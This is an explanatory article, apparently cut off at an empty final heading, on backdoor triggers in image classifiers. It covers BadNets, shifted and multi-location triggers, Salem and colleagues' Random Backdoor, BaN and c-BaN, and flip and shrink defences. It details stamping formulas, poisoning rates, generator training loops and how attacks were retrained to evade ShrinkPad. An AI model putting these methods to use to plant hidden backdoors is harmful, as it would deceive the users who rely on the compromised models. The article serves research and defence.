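# Backdoor triggers that work in more than one place, and triggers optimised to excite chosen neurons

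## What a backdoor trigger is and which of its features can vary

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular addition, called the trigger. The network works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it produces an answer that an attacker chose in advance. Some authors call backdoors "trojans". Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The trigger is then usually a small patch of altered pixels.

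An attacker can keep a trigger patch in one corner of the image or put it in several places, and can make it a plain white square, random noise, or a pattern found by lengthy computation. Separate bodies of research cover triggers whose position and appearance change from use to use, and triggers whose pixels are computed to strongly excite chosen units inside the network.

### How an image classifier works

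A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. A classifier turns that grid into a list of probabilities, one per label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation.

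Suppose a neuron receives 0.2 and 0.9, with weights 1 and 2 and a bias of −0.5. The sum is 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.5. A common choice of function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 1.5. For a whole layer at once the rule is

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} holds the activations of the layer before, w_i the weights, b_i the biases, and φ is the fixed function. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. There each neuron receives only a small region of the layer before, and a whole group of neurons shares one set of weights, known as a filter.

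Training sets the network's weights. It needs example images with correct labels, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which is how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

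Gradient descent can adjust a model's input as well as its weights. An attacker's basic method for computing a trigger is to freeze the weights and use gradient descent to adjust the input's pixels.

### BadNets and the stamp in the corner

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example of a backdoor. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the number and size of the layers, and the trainer sends back the weights. A malicious trainer has to fit the trigger detector inside the weights of the network the user ordered, because the user would notice if a second network were added to detect the trigger.

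An attacker can install a backdoor through ordinary training. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the label the attacker wants (the target label), and trains the network on the originals and the copies together. Gradient descent lowers the loss on both the clean and the stamped images, so the network learns to classify clean images correctly and to give stamped ones the target label. The user's own test images don't contain the trigger, so testing on them doesn't reveal the backdoor.

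Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, illustrate BadNets with a white square that always sits in the top-left corner. They write the stamping step as a formula:

x_bd = t·κ + x·(1 − κ)

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger's pattern, and κ is the mask, a grid with ones where the trigger goes and zeros elsewhere. The multiplication works pixel by pixel. On an image of three by three pixels, with a white square of two by two, it looks like this:

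```
image x          pattern t    mask κ       result x_bd
0.2  0.4  0.1    1  1  0      1  1  0      1.0  1.0  0.1
0.3  0.9  0.5    1  1  0      1  1  0      1.0  1.0  0.5
0.0  0.6  0.7    0  0  0      0  0  0      0.0  0.6  0.7
```

In the top-left pixel the mask is 1, so the result is 1·1 + 0.2·0 = 1, and the trigger replaces the image. In the top-right pixel the mask is 0, so the result is 0·0 + 0.1·1 = 0.1, and the image is unchanged. To move the trigger, the attacker shifts the ones in κ and the pattern in t together. To change its appearance, the attacker keeps κ fixed and changes the numbers in t. A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the trigger with the image. If the top-left mask value were 0.5, that pixel would be 1·0.5 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.6.

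In the BadNets experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels as the trigger, placed in the bottom-right corner, where the digit images are always dark. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's. The backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

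Their second experiment used photographs of American road signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They had placed the stamps using the recorded outline of each sign, scaling the sticker to fit. So even this textbook example of a fixed trigger was fixed only relative to the sign, and its position in the photograph varied.

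In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still affected the network's accuracy after it was retrained for a different task. The researchers kept the convolutional layers and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor, put through the same steps, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the three groups by 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell further on signs with the trigger, to 45.1%, and also fell on ordinary signs, to 68.3%.

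### Two numbers for judging a backdoor

Papers on backdoors nearly always report two figures, both defined in the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Clean accuracy, which the survey calls benign accuracy, is the share of ordinary test inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because the buyer will reject a model that fails on ordinary inputs.

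Neither number means much alone. Clean accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of a clean model. Salem and colleagues report 70% on a set of celebrity faces, but their clean model also scores 70%, so the low figure is not a sign that the attack damaged the model. An average can also hide damage to particular classes. In the BadNets experiment with the bomb sticker, average accuracy on ordinary road signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a buyer who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious.

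Salem and colleagues measure the attack success rate by stamping the trigger on every image in the test set, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. This matters little for attacks that reach 100%, but when a defence is reported to lower the rate to 10%, the trigger may no longer be having any effect. Comparisons between papers also need care, because new methods were often tested against only a few older ones, on few models and datasets. *BackdoorBench* (2024) addressed this by running 11,492 pairings of attack and defence under one protocol.

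### What the attacker controls

Backdoor papers assume quite different attackers, and the assumption limits which triggers are possible.

The weakest attacker can only poison training data. The victim downloads images from the internet or a supplier and trains on them without knowing that some have been stamped and mislabelled. In the BadNets digit experiments, the attack succeeded when a tenth of the images were stamped. In slides published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev warns that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can cause failures. His figure concerns generative AI systems and every kind of poisoning, so it doesn't estimate how much data an attacker would need to poison to use a patch on a road sign as a trigger.

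An attacker who controls training can choose the data, the loss and the settings, and can even set the weights directly. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker all of this, though in practice they mostly poisoned the data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights by hand in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and kept the attack success rate above 96% on four datasets and four network designs.

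Some attackers have a finished model but not the data used to train it. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who downloads a published network, alters it and redistributes it. Without the original images, the attacker has to construct substitutes from the model itself before retraining it.

Li and colleagues order the usual scenarios by how much power the attacker has, from supplying the data, to supplying the training, to supplying the model. Liu and colleagues' attacker does not fit this order, because they can change every weight but do not have the training set. They therefore cannot follow the BadNets recipe as written, which starts with the training set.

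A victim of data poisoning holds the stamped images and could in principle find them. But *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, notes that in most other cases the attacker doesn't need to show anyone a triggered input before the attack, so inspecting data beforehand doesn't help. The review also covers other ways to plant a backdoor, such as tampering with the training code or with a model already in use. NIST's official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) likewise sorts them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

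*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners to assess how realistic such attacks are. It found that 48.1% said they take models from third parties and train them further, while only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. These figures show that practitioners are exposed to the risk, but they are not evidence that anyone has been attacked.

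### Three questions about a trigger

"Dynamic" and "optimised" describe different features of a trigger, but they are easy to confuse because both suggest something more sophisticated than a white square.

Triggers differ in where they can be placed. Some have a single permitted position. A multi-location trigger works at every position in a finite list, called the location set K, on which the attacker trained the network. Only a trigger that works anywhere in the image, including at positions not used in training, is location-free.

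The pattern can also vary. BadNets stamps the same pattern every time, but an attacker can instead draw new pixels for each use or compute them from the image being stamped. A trigger computed from the image is called input-aware. A trigger is static if its pattern and location are both fixed, and dynamic if either changes between uses.

The last feature that can vary is how the attacker chooses the pattern. Often the pattern is arbitrary, such as a yellow square, and only training links it to the target label. Alternatively, the attacker can optimise the pattern on the model's output, adjusting pixels so that the final answer moves towards the target label. Or the attacker can pick neurons in the middle of the network and adjust the pixels until those neurons have high activations, regardless of the model's output at that point. This produces a neuron-targeting trigger, and further training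 then ties the excited neurons to the target label. In BadNets, by contrast, the trigger comes first, and training produces neurons that respond to it.

Surveys classify backdoor attacks differently. Li and colleagues distinguish optimised from non-optimised triggers, and triggers shared by all images from those specific to one, but they don't include location among their criteria. In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) separate attacks that treat the model as a black box and alter only its data from attacks that exploit the link between the trigger and the model's internals. They put Liu and colleagues' work in the second group.

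The table sorts four papers by the three questions. The fourth, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), trains a second network to produce a different trigger for every image. Salem and colleagues' paper has two rows because their simplest method, Random Backdoor, draws its patterns at random, while their other two, BaN and c-BaN, use a trained generator.

| Attack | Where may the trigger sit? | Does the pattern vary? | What was the pattern chosen to do? |
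|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues (BadNets) | One corner for digits; one place on the sign for road signs | No | Nothing; it is arbitrary |
| Liu and colleagues | One mask, chosen beforehand | No | Excite selected internal neurons |
| Salem and colleagues, Random Backdoor | Any position in a location set | Yes, drawn at random | Nothing; it is arbitrary |
| Salem and colleagues, BaN and c-BaN | Any position in a location set | Yes, generated from random numbers | Produce the target label at the output |
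| Nguyen and Tran | Wherever a mask set in advance allows | Yes, computed from each image | Produce the target label at the output |

The table's entry for Nguyen and Tran is less certain than it looks. Their overview figure shows the generator producing both the mask and the pattern, but in their description of the method it produces only the pattern, which they then combine with a predefined mask. The table follows the description.

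Liu and colleagues' trigger is optimised and static. The attacker can choose any shape and position for the mask, but must choose before the optimisation starts, because it fits the pixels to that position. Random Backdoor's trigger constantly moves and changes, but the attacker doesn't optimise its pixels. An attacker can therefore optimise a trigger without making it move, or the reverse. None of the four papers combines a moving trigger with a pattern computed to excite chosen neurons.

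## Why a fixed trigger usually fails when it is moved

A backdoor trained on a white square in one corner of the image often stops working when the square is moved a few pixels. Later layers can make the backdoor depend on the square's position, even though a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere and so responds to the square wherever it is.

Suppose an image is a single row of six pixels, and a filter covers two neighbouring pixels at a time. The filter has two weights of 1, a bias of −1.5 and a ReLU, so its activation is positive only when both pixels are bright. The trigger is a pair of white pixels on a black row. The next layer computes a score for the target label, with a separate weight for each of the filter's five positions. Suppose training has set those weights to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4.

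```
                    pixels         filter activations    score
trained position    0 0 0 0 1 1    0  0    0  0  0.5     4 · 0.5 = 2
moved               0 1 1 0 0 0    0  0.5  0  0  0       0 · 0.5 = 0
```

The filter responds just as strongly to the moved trigger, and its activation shifts by three places, as the patch did. The score still drops to zero because the activation is now multiplied by a weight of 0. Training did not raise that weight because a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, and the trigger never produced an activation there during training.

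A different next layer could avoid this. If it took the largest of the five activations and multiplied it by 4, the score would be 2 in both cases. Many networks contain steps like this, called pooling, but some information about position usually remains. Convolutional layers usually pad the edges of the image with zeros, so a filter near a corner receives inputs it gets nowhere else. Later layers can therefore learn to respond to a patch beside an edge. How much a particular network depends on position has to be measured.

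### A shift of two or three pixels

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) measured how moving the trigger affects BadNets. The researchers used two common convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black and grey square in the bottom-right corner of a quarter of the training images. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in that position, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width.

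The researchers shifted and cropped the training images at random, which is standard practice, but stamped the trigger afterwards, so it always covered exactly the same pixels. This probably made the drop steeper. An attacker needs control of training to stamp the trigger after cropping. If the attacker only supplies poisoned images, the victim's random crops would move the trigger by up to four pixels, and the network would learn it at a range of positions.

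Li and colleagues also left the square in place and changed the colour of its grey pixels, which had the value 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening them made the success rate fall sharply, while brightening them had no effect. The researchers conclude that backdoors are sensitive to appearance as well as location, but their evidence on location is much stronger. In their other tests on ResNet-34, random noise strong enough to cut accuracy on ordinary images to 36.4% left the BadNets success rate at 100%, as did every change to the hue, contrast, brightness and saturation of the whole image.

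### Vision transformers and object detectors

These networks date from before 2020, and many newer image models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then applies self-attention, which lets the result for each patch depend on all the others, however far apart they are. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of network in *PASTA* by training each with a trigger in one place and then testing it with the trigger in many places.

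They used a small network with three convolutional layers and tested a three-by-three trigger at all 900 possible positions in CIFAR-10 images. The success rate was high only at the exact trained position and averaged about 10% over all positions. For the transformer, they used larger photographs, divided into 196 patches, and a trigger that filled one patch. When they trained with the trigger at the centre, the average success rate over all 196 patches was 99.30% if the trigger replaced the original pixels and 79.76% if they added a fainter version to the original pixels. However, the trigger worked much less well in the corner patches, and a faint trigger trained in the top-left patch worked well only in that patch's row and column.

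The two results aren't quite comparable because the researchers moved the trigger one pixel at a time in the convolutional network but a whole patch at a time in the transformer. In the transformer, the trigger therefore always lined up with the patch grid. A shift of three pixels would have split it between patches, which these experiments didn't test.

Some triggers also fail in a transformer when they are moved. When Liu and colleagues gave a transformer a BadNets trigger the size of one patch, it succeeded on at least 97.77% of images at the trained position on each of four datasets. Averaged over all patches, the success rate was between 11% and 15% on three of the datasets and 1.17% on the fourth, the full thousand-class ImageNet. The researchers find that stronger triggers work over a wider area, but strength can't be the whole explanation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the BadNets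 trigger and one from the BadViT attack altered the images by almost the same amount, yet the BadNets trigger's success rate averaged 14.27% across the patches and the BadViT trigger's averaged 100%. BadViT optimises its pattern to attract as much of the transformer's attention as possible, so the choice of pattern seems to matter a great deal.

The same team (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026, *DETOUR*) tested an object detector, a model that finds and labels each object in a scene. They used DETR, which has convolutional layers followed by a transformer, and trained it with a fixed patch of 50 by 50 pixels in the top-left corner of images measuring 640 by 640. Averaged over six attack goals, such as relabelling objects or making them disappear from the output, the success rate was 94.37% with the patch in the corner and 20.54% with it at positions across the whole image. The whole-image rate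 ranged from 4.45% when the goal was to relabel every object as a person to 58.25% for a goal that made the detector report objects that weren't there. When the researchers moved the patch in steps of two to four pixels within a small area near the corner, however, it still worked about 83% of the time.

The sharp drop in a trigger's effectiveness after a move of two or three pixels was found in convolutional classifiers trained with the trigger at one exact spot. In the newer models, a fixed trigger can still work after a short move, and some triggers still work after a long one.

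### Flipping and shrinking as a defence

If a small shift disables a trigger, a user can try shifting every image before classifying it, without knowing whether there is a trigger or where it is. Li and colleagues tried flipping the image left to right. They also tried ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and randomly pads it with black pixels to restore its original size, changing both the position and the size of any trigger. Neither method requires clean data or changes to the model.

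The researchers then improved the attack to get round the defence. During training they randomly flipped the stamped images and shrank them by up to four pixels, with new settings each time, so that the network was trained on the trigger in many positions and sizes. In the version they used to test the defences, they transformed the clean training images too, because otherwise the black border that ShrinkPad adds might have become a trigger. The table gives attack success rates on VGG-19. The label-consistent attack is an older method that stamps only images already in the target class.

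| Attack | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| BadNets, trained on transformed triggers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent, trained on transformed triggers | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

Flipping had no effect on the label-consistent attack because its symmetrical trigger looks the same when flipped. Against BadNets, flipping lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from 91.9% to 91.0%, while shrinking by four pixels lowered it to 87.6%.

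Using an optimised pattern as the trigger didn't help either. The researchers repeated the BadNets attack with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance to mislead a clean network on many different images. Flipping cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and to 0.7% on ResNet-34.

Training on transformed triggers defeats the defence only within the range of transformations the attacker trained on. When the defender shrank images by more than four pixels, the improved attacks' success rates also fell steeply. The defender can't shrink images much further because this lowers the network's accuracy, and an attacker who expects it can train on a wider range. Varied training can also weaken the attack itself. With no defence in place, the label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, which the researchers attributed to having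 too few stamped images to teach the network so many versions of the trigger. Salem and colleagues' location sets also rely on varied training, but with a fixed list of positions.

### Triggers in front of a camera

An attacker who edits an image file can put every pixel of the trigger exactly where it was during training, but one who sticks a trigger on a real object cannot. The trigger gets larger in the picture as the camera moves closer, shifts across the frame if the camera turns slightly, and becomes skewed when viewed at an angle. Even a stationary trigger, like the roadside billboard in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, changes place and size in the picture as a car approaches.

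Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) focus on this in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a shorter version of the 2020 paper. They printed some stamped CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets model gave the target label for none of the photographs, while the model trained on transformed triggers gave it for all of them. The demonstration used only a handful of pictures, and the paper gives no success rate.

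The Post-it note on a real stop sign did fool Gu and colleagues' network, probably because the network had already seen stickers at many positions and sizes during training. Each sticker had a fixed place on the sign, but the signs themselves varied in position and size from image to image.

Liu and colleagues later measured the effect of distance in *DETOUR*. They trained the detector on a trigger 50 pixels wide, then resized the trigger without moving its corner. The success rate was 87% at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels, so a trigger is more likely to fail when seen from too far away than from too close. To make the backdoor more reliable, they photographed a mug from several angles and used the pictures as triggers, varying their size and position in the training images. The success rate averaged across the image rose to 91.35%. For this test they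 pasted the mug into existing photographs, so the figure doesn't include the effects of lighting or of a real camera.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, criticise earlier attacks on object detectors for their lack of physical testing. Their method adds a penalty during training whenever the detector still favours an object's true class despite the trigger. They report that the resulting backdoor works across positions and sizes, and carries over from digital images to physical ones better than earlier attacks do.

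### Using position as a signal

An attacker can also use this sensitivity to location. If a trigger in one place does not activate a backdoor trained with the trigger in another, the attacker can give each place its own target label.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SFIBA*, build an attack on this idea and offer a proof that moving an invisible trigger cancels it. The proof replaces the neural network with a simpler classifier, a kernel regression, which compares the input x with every training image x_i:

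p(x) = [sum of K(x, x_i) over images with the target label] / [sum of K(x, x_i) over all images]

K(x, x_i) = exp(−2γ‖x − x_i‖²)

Here p is the probability of the target label. K is 1 for two identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ, at a rate set by the constant γ. Yin and colleagues assume that the training set contains as many stamped images as clean ones. When the trigger is in its trained block of pixels, that block matches the stamped images better than the clean ones, and p rises above 0.5. If the trigger is moved to a block that doesn't overlap the first, the old block holds ordinary pixels again, which match the clean images better. The new block contains the trigger, but an invisible trigger barely changes the distances between images. So p is almost the same as it would be without the trigger, and stays below 0.5.

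This argument may not prove much about real networks. The kernel compares images pixel by pixel and has no equivalent of the convolutional filters that could recognise a moved patch in a real network. The argument assumes that about 50% of images are stamped, while the paper's own experiments stamp 2.5% to 3%. With ten classes, a label can also win with a probability below 0.5. Finally, the argument works only if the same faint trigger changes K a lot in the old block and hardly at all in the new one.

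The experiments are more convincing. Yin and colleagues divide the image into separate blocks and assign each target label one block and one of the three colour channels. CIFAR-10 images have room for four blocks, with gaps between them so that random shifts in training don't make them overlap. Four blocks in three channels give 12 combinations, enough for all ten classes. Triggers in neighbouring blocks also have different textures, one horizontal and the other vertical. The average success rate was above 99% across three datasets, with two networks per dataset. Networks can evidently learn to distinguish trigger positions when those positions have different labels in training, though this is an easier test than moving a trigger to a position where the network has never seen it.

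In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) use the transformation itself as the trigger instead of a patch. One version rotates the whole image 16 degrees anticlockwise, and the other shifts it six pixels to the right. They transformed 5% of the training images this way and gave them the target label. They rotated the rest at random by up to 10 degrees either way, or shifted them by up to three pixels, and kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn to respond only to the chosen amount. Both versions succeeded more than 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs.

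The attack also worked on a few photographs of real traffic signs. The model labelled those taken at the chosen angle as signs for a speed limit of 30 and classified the others correctly. In the digital tests, however, some rotations and shifts close to the chosen ones also set off the backdoor fairly often.

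## Triggers trained to work at several locations

An attacker who wants a trigger to work in several places can put it in all of them during training. Salem and colleagues used this method in their three dynamic attacks, Random Backdoor, BaN and c-BaN. The attacker defines a set of locations, K, and picks one at random each time they add a trigger to an image. The pattern also varies. The researchers wanted this variety because a defender who obtains a single image with a static trigger can cut out the patch, stamp it on other images and retrain the network on them until the patch stops working.

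### Random Backdoor

Random Backdoor follows the BadNets recipe with two changes. For every image that needs a trigger, the attacker draws each pixel of the patch at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The attacker then draws a position from K, stamps the patch there and gives the image the target label. The aim is a network M for which

M(A(x, t, κ)) = ℓ

for every image x, every pattern t and every position κ in K. Here A is the stamping step and ℓ is the target label.

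A colour patch of five by five pixels contains 75 random numbers, so the network almost never receives the same pattern twice and can't memorise one. It has to learn something that all the patches share, most likely the look of a small square of noise in one of the listed places. A plain white square is one of the possible patterns, but in practice random drawing never produces it, so the training doesn't ensure that a white square would work.

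Poisoning the victim's training data is enough for this attack.

Matters get more complicated when the attacker wants a choice of target labels. A patch of noise contains no information about which label the attacker wants, so the position has to supply it. Salem and colleagues divide the image into regions, give each label its own region, and let the trigger move up and down inside it. For six labels, the division might look like this:

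```
label 1  |  label 2  |  label 3
---------+-----------+---------
label 4  |  label 5  |  label 6
```

The same patch produces label 1 in the top left and label 6 in the bottom right. The attacker can divide the positions in other ways, as long as no two labels share a position. With several labels, the network has to give the same label when the patch moves slightly within a region and a different label when it moves to another region. Yin and colleagues still relied on position in this way in 2025.

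### BaN: a generator trained together with the classifier

BaN (Backdoor Generating Network) is a small network, called the generator, that turns a list of random numbers into the pixels of a trigger. The random numbers pass through layers of 64, 128 and 128 neurons, and a final layer produces one value for each pixel of the patch. A sigmoid function then maps each value to between 0 and 1.

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, repeating these steps:

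1. The classifier labels a batch of clean images. The training program computes the clean loss, φ_c, which is the cross-entropy between the classifier's answers and the correct labels.
2. The program draws a fresh list of random numbers for each image, and the generator turns each list into a trigger.
3. The program stamps the triggers on the images at positions drawn from K.
4. The classifier labels the stamped images. The program computes the backdoor loss, φ_bd, which is the cross-entropy between these answers and the target label.
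5. The program adjusts the classifier's weights to lower φ_c + φ_bd, and the generator's weights to lower φ_bd alone.

Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to a clean image's correct label, and 0.1 to the target label when the image has a trigger. Then φ_c is about 0.22 and φ_bd about 2.30. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the total, 2.52, so the classifier can't learn the backdoor by forgetting its ordinary task. It adjusts the generator's weights to reduce only φ_bd. Adding φ_c to the generator's loss would change nothing, because clean images contain no trigger and so φ_c doesn't depend on the generator.

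BaN trains its generator by backpropagating the gradient of φ_bd through the classifier to the patch's pixels, and from there to the generator's weights. It therefore optimises its patterns based on the classifier's final output.

Salem and colleagues took inspiration from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and competes with a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell them from real ones. In BaN, the generator and the classifier cooperate instead, because both lower φ_bd. The generator finds patterns that the classifier can learn easily, while the classifier learns to recognise whatever the generator produces.

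This arrangement doesn't reward variety, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, BaN's triggers all looked very similar, whatever random numbers went in. The researchers fixed this by adding dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, after the generator's last layer. The triggers then looked clearly different, and the attack still succeeded on 100% of images, with 99% accuracy on clean ones. Because this dropout acts directly on the trigger's pixels, some of the new variety may be blank pixels in random places. Before the fix, BaN on MNIST was close to an attack with one pattern that appeared in several places, so a high success rate is no evidence that a trigger's pattern varies.

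With several target labels, the program repeats steps 2 to 4 for each label and adds up the backdoor losses. The generator receives no information about the label, so each label again needs its own positions.

### c-BaN: putting the label into the pattern

The conditional Backdoor Generating Network, c-BaN, gives the generator the target label as a second input. This input is a list of zeros with a single one in the target label's place. The generator's first layer converts the label and the random numbers into separate lists of equal length, so that both have equal weight, and then joins the lists. The rest of the generator and the training steps stay the same, except that every label can now use every position in K.

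c-BaN's generator can produce one family of patterns for "ship" and another for "cat", and the classifier learns to tell them apart. Only c-BaN makes the label independent of the trigger's location, so a "ship" trigger and a "cat" trigger can appear in the same place on the same picture. If the attacker has only one target label, c-BaN is the same as BaN.

| Technique | Source of the pattern | What selects the label when there are several | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (clean model: 92.4%) |
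|---|---|---|---|
| Random Backdoor | Random noise | Location | 92% |
| BaN | Generator given random numbers | Location | 92.1% |
| c-BaN | Generator given random numbers and the label | Pattern | 92% |

### Results on three image sets

Salem and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For CelebA they combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile) into eight classes, and used 10,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained small convolutional networks from scratch for MNIST and CelebA, and started from a pretrained VGG-19 for CIFAR-10.

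The experiments used four trigger positions. Random Backdoor and BaN cannot give ten labels separate positions if there are only four in total, so these two techniques presumably used four positions per label.

Every technique had an attack success rate at or near 100% on every dataset, whether the attack used one target label or every class as a target. The CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table come from the version with every class as a target. On MNIST, the clean model and c-BaN reached 99% accuracy, while Random Backdoor and BaN reached 98%. On CelebA, Random Backdoor and BaN scored about two percentage points above the clean model's 70%. The researchers suggest that the extra stamped images reduced overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training images.

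Plain noise already succeeded every time, so these scores don't show any advantage for the generators. BaN and c-BaN are useful because they give the attacker more freedom. c-BaN lets several labels share positions, and both techniques let the attacker add terms to the loss, for instance to penalise patterns that a particular detector would catch.

The attack needed a lot of stamped data. Salem and colleagues trained c-BaN on MNIST with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the images stamped. The attack succeeded on every image at 30%, but its success rate began to fall below that, although accuracy on clean images stayed the same. They describe the 30% as an overhead for each target label, which suggests that an attack on all ten labels needs considerably more.

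They then brought the share down to about 10% by training the generator beforehand. They trained BaN and c-BaN on CIFAR-10, used them to make triggers, averaged the three colour channels to make the triggers grey, and stamped these on MNIST images. A new network trained on this data gave the target label to every triggered image. The researchers attribute the lower share to the absence of joint training. This is plausible, because in joint training the patterns keep changing while the classifier is learning them. With a generator trained beforehand, the attacker only has to poison the data, but can no longer adapt the triggers to the victim's network or add terms to its loss.

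Trigger size also affected c-BaN's results on MNIST, where the researchers tested triggers from one pixel to six by six pixels. The network learned the backdoor less reliably as triggers got smaller. The smallest triggers also reduced accuracy on clean images, probably because a few pixels of a changing pattern are hard to tell from part of a digit. At five by five pixels, the success rate reached 100%, with 99% accuracy on clean images.

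### Sixteen positions out of 784

In these experiments, Salem and colleagues draw trigger locations at random from a short list. They describe the locations as random, which can easily give the impression that the triggers work anywhere.

The researchers also retrained c-BaN on CIFAR-10 with longer lists of 8 and then 16 positions. Both times the network reached the same 92% on clean images and 100% on triggered ones. Results on CelebA were similar. They then replaced the list with a sliding window that allowed every position in the image. Performance dropped significantly on both triggered and clean images, but they don't give figures for the drop or explain it.

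A five-by-five patch can sit at 28 × 28 = 784 positions in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, so a list of 16 positions covers 2% of them. The researchers measured the success rate only at the listed positions, so a score of 100% does not show whether the trigger works at the other 768. c-BaN is therefore a multi-location attack, and the one attempt to make it location-free failed.

The failure may be due to c-BaN itself. Its classifier has to tell ten families of patterns apart while the generator is still changing them. Doing this at every position is much harder than spotting one fixed patch at every position. The sliding-window result doesn't rule out training a network to recognise a fixed patch anywhere, and other researchers have since succeeded with that approach.

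### What happens after a flip or a crop

Flipping or cropping an image moves the trigger to places the attacker didn't choose. Salem and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 without retraining the networks. For the crop, they added a four-pixel black border to each image and then cut out a random window of the original size. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Change to the image | Random Backdoor, one target label | c-BaN, ten target labels |
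|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Flip | 93.4% | 88.6% |
| Pad and crop | 89.2% | 73.2% |

Flipping did not significantly change accuracy on ordinary images. Cropping lowered it by 0.25 points for the Random Backdoor network and 0.7 points for the c-BaN network.

The crop is the more informative test. The window can land in 9 × 9 = 81 places, and in 72 of them the trigger moves by at least two pixels horizontally or vertically. Li and colleagues found that moving the trigger two or three pixels cut the success rate of BadNets to below half on the same dataset, also with VGG-19. Random Backdoor still succeeded on 89.2% of images, so training at several positions seems to have made the network somewhat tolerant of positions in between. Part of the difference may come from the patches, since a network that responds to any patch of noise may also be less sensitive to where the patch begins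 and ends.

Flipping the image probably disrupts these triggers less. For one experiment, the researchers moved the MNIST triggers from their usual positions to the middle of the image because the corners of digit images are always black. This suggests that they usually placed triggers in or near the corners. A flip moves a patch from one corner to the opposite one, which may well be another location where the trigger was trained to work.

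c-BaN lost more than Random Backdoor in both tests. Noise is still noise after a flip or the loss of a few edge pixels, but c-BaN's patterns also determine the label, and a mirrored or clipped pattern may no longer match the right one. The comparison has a flaw, though. The two networks differed in the number of target labels as well as in technique, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

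Salem and colleagues also added flips, crops and resizing to training, and report that the results barely changed. This is surprising, because Li and colleagues restored BadNets to 100% by training on transformed triggers. The order of the steps could explain the difference. Li and colleagues transformed the images after stamping them, which moved the triggers. If Salem and colleagues transformed the images first, the triggers would have stayed in their listed places.

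### Placing the patch anywhere during training

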